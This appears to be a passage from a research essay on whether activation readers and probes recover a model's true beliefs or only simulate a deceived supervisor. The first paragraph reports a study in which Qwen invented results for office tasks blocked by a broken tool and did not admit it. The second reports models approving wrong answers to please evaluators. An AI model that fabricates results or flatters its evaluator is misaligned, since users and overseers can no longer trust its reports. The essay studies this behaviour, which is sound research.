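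Bazzani and Mossing come closer to testing what a deceived supervisor would miss. They gave Qwen office tasks that it couldn't finish because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. Some descriptions of its activations revealed the fabrication with phrases such as "mock license records", while only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts raised a false alarm. A supervisor who saw only the final answer would have believed it, but one who read the whole transcript could have noticed the broken tool, so a simulator of the second supervisor would also pass this test.

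The same difficulty affects *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method meant to avoid the need for a reader. The method adds a line to each training prompt stating how easily the evaluator is swayed, then asks the finished model to answer for an evaluator who cannot be swayed at all. The extra line adds almost no computation. On one-digit sums, the method cut the rate at which the model approved wrong answers from 48% to 22% on average, although three of the nine training runs did not improve in this way. Pleasing an evaluator who cannot be swayed is the same as telling the truth about a one-digit sum, but in the diamond case the model might answer for an evaluator who watches the video and is fooled.

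ARC's reply does not show that present readers are simulators, and the quirky models give some reason to think they are not. Training could have produced probes that followed the model's output, but probes on the middle layers usually tracked the truth instead. This makes it more likely that honest reporting takes little compute, though it does not prove it. It is unclear how far the result extends to stronger models, because the largest quirky model had 12 billion parameters and a method that finds the honest reporter at one size can favor the simulator at a larger one. Researchers have used the autoencoders to read much more capable models, but they had no independent record of what those models believed.
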